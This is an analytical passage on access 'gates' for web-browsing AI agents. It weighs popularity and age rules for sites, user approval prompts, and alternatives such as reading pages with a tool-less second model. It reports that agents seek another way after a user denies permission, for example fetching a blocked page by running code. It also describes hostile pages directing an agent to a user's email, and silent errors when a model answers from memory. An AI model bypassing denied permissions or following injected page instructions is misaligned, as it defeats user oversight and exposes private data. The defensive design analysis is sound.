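How many sources a strict popularity rule would block also depends on the AI system. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top 1,000 sites supplied 36.5% of the sources for AI Overviews but only 27.9% for Gemini. This may be partly because many popular publishers don't want Gemini to use their pages. Gemini never cited 21 of them, including the BBC, Reuters and the New York Times, and all 21 blocked the crawler setting that controls this use. A strict popularity rule would leave such a system with even fewer sources, because it would remove small sites when some large ones have already opted out.

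The loss looks greater if we count each domain once instead of counting every citation. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that only 45% to 57% of the domains cited by six AI search engines were in Tranco's ranking. The two counts differ because a few sites receive many citations. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that 72% to 88% of the domains cited by four such services had no more than two citations each, while the top 25 domains received 16% to 32% of all citations.

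In the same data, 439 of the 125,555 domains that AI and ordinary search engines returned had flags from at least two security vendors on VirusTotal. If half the domains were unranked, including all 439 flagged ones, a popularity rule that refused unranked domains would block about 142 unflagged domains for each flagged one. Some flagged domains are probably ranked, which would make the ratio worse.

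Researchers disagree about whether AI search uses small sites more than ordinary search does. Studies by Kirsten and colleagues and by Grossman and colleagues found that it generally does. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, found the opposite for AI Overviews, using a different set of queries in 243 countries.

All these studies measured the sources of AI search answers, not the pages that agents open while carrying out tasks. An agent that pays bills may need only a few large sites, while one that looks for a local plumber may need mostly small ones.

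### When another site will do

An agent can sometimes complete a task even when the gate blocks a page. Kirsten and colleagues found that the first five ordinary search results usually covered most of the concepts relevant to a query, so an agent that loses half its sources can often still answer a general question. But if the user wants to book a table at a particular restaurant and the gate blocks that restaurant's site, the agent can't find a substitute.

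Blocking a page can also cause errors that the user doesn't notice. In the same study, GPT-4o could choose whether to search. It lacked recent information and so wrongly reported that the boxer Ricky Hatton was alive. A gate that blocks pages too new for a crawler's index could lead to similar mistakes if the model answers from memory instead of telling the user that it couldn't open the page.

### Who gets blocked

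A popularity list ranks sites by total use, so it disadvantages sites with a small potential audience. A newspaper in a language with 20,000 speakers could reach all of them and still have fewer readers than an ordinary English recipe blog. Parish councils, village schools and local tradespeople have the same problem. A popularity rule could block a new bakery's site for as long as it exists, whereas an age rule might block it for only a month.

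The data behind a popularity list can also put sites from some regions at a disadvantage. Quantcast's list counted only visits from the United States, and Le Pochat and colleagues warn that other publishers' data may also favour certain regions or groups of users. A separate list for each country would admit more local sites but would be easier to manipulate, since an attacker would need less fake traffic to rank highly in a small country.

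A new project's website can fail several rules at once. The website for a disaster appeal may be two days old, unranked and missing from every index when people most want to donate. Scammers also set up fake appeals after disasters, so a gate can't simply exempt disaster appeals.

Some changes that make a gate more secure also harm honest small sites. If the gate scores each customer of a hosting platform separately, it treats a student's project page as new and unranked. An exact-address check can refuse a page on a long-established site if the page appeared this morning or its address contains a booking reference.

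A popularity rule could also become harder for new sites to meet if agents make a growing share of web visits. A site needs visitors to get onto a popularity list, but agents would open only sites already on it. Aral and colleagues raise a similar concern that AI search could concentrate the production of information among the largest publishers.

### Sites that are allowed one day and refused the next

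In 2018, about half of Alexa's top million changed every day, as did about 10% of Umbrella's list. A gate based on Alexa's current list could have let an agent start an order at a shop on Monday and blocked the same shop on Tuesday, even though the shop hadn't changed. Tranco's 30-day average reduced the daily change to 0.6%, which is still about 6,000 sites on a list of a million.

A list's publisher can also change its methods without warning. Quantcast's list usually had about 520,000 sites until November 2018, when it shrank to around 40,000, apparently because the company stopped ranking almost all sites whose traffic it only estimated. Many very popular sites disappeared, and a gate that downloaded the list automatically would have suddenly started blocking them.

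A gate can avoid blocking some legitimate sites by admitting a site when it enters the popularity list and removing it only after it has been absent for a month. However, an attacker who fakes popularity for one day then has access for a month, so the gate still needs a way to remove a site immediately when there is evidence of abuse. The gate should also keep the previous list if a new one is suddenly much shorter.

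Even when the gate's list stays the same, an agent's results can vary because AI systems don't always choose the same sources. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months, only 18% of the pages used by AI Overviews appeared in both runs, compared with 45% for ordinary search. A user may therefore see a refusal on one attempt and none on the next.

### Warnings that people stop reading

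Asking the user avoids mistaken refusals only if people keep reading the warnings, and OpenAI warns that frequent false alarms can make them stop.

The best evidence comes from approval prompts in programming tools. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove they are careless. If a gate asked about every new domain and 1.27% were malicious, a user who judged each one correctly would still approve almost 99%.

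Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to replace most prompts with the automatic check. But other research also found problems with how users review agents' actions. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let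 the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the action would do.

If people judged web addresses as poorly as Anthropic's testers judged commands, a gate that required approval for every new domain would show users about 570 unnecessary prompts for each malicious domain they refused. At the 5% rate, it would show more than 1,500.

Prompts might help more if they showed the user more than an unfamiliar address. For example, a prompt could show that a shop's domain is nine days old and that the agent is about to enter a card number there. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse.

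When an agent asks for approval may also matter. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but 3% of individual permission requests. Before it starts, an agent could list the unfamiliar sites it expects to use and ask about them together. Users might pay more attention to this than to a series of interruptions, though they may reject plans because they dislike the approach, not because they have noticed a danger.

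### Alternatives to refusal

A gate that distrusts a site can limit what the agent does there instead of blocking it. The main options preserve different parts of the task:

| Response | What the agent can still do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Use another site | Most general research | The task may need this particular site |
| Read the page with no private data in context | Check prices, menus or opening hours | The page may be false, or its instructions may reach the main agent |
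| Open the site without logging in | Use public pages and guest checkouts | The agent may leak private data from the conversation |
| Ask the user | Anything the user approves | The user may approve without reading |

To read a page without exposing private data to it, the gate can use a second model that has no tools, as SPIDES does, and accept only simple values from that model, as Nikolić and colleagues do. The second model should receive no information about the user beyond the question it has to answer. Even that question can reveal something private, for example if it mentions an illness.

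Opening a site without logging in protects the user's accounts only if the agent uses a browser session that isn't signed in to anything. If the session is signed in to the user's email, a hostile page could direct the agent there. A separate session doesn't remove what the user has already told the agent, so it works best with a clean context.

Whichever response the gate uses has to apply to all the agent's tools. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way to finish a task after a user denies permission. Otherwise, an agent that can't open a site in its browser might download the page by running code.

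Suppose a user wants a table at a restaurant that opened last week. Its website is new and unranked, so a strict gate would refuse it. A more flexible gate could have a second model read the opening hours and available times, then open the booking form in a session that isn't signed in to anything. It would need to ask the user only once, just before sending a name and phone number.
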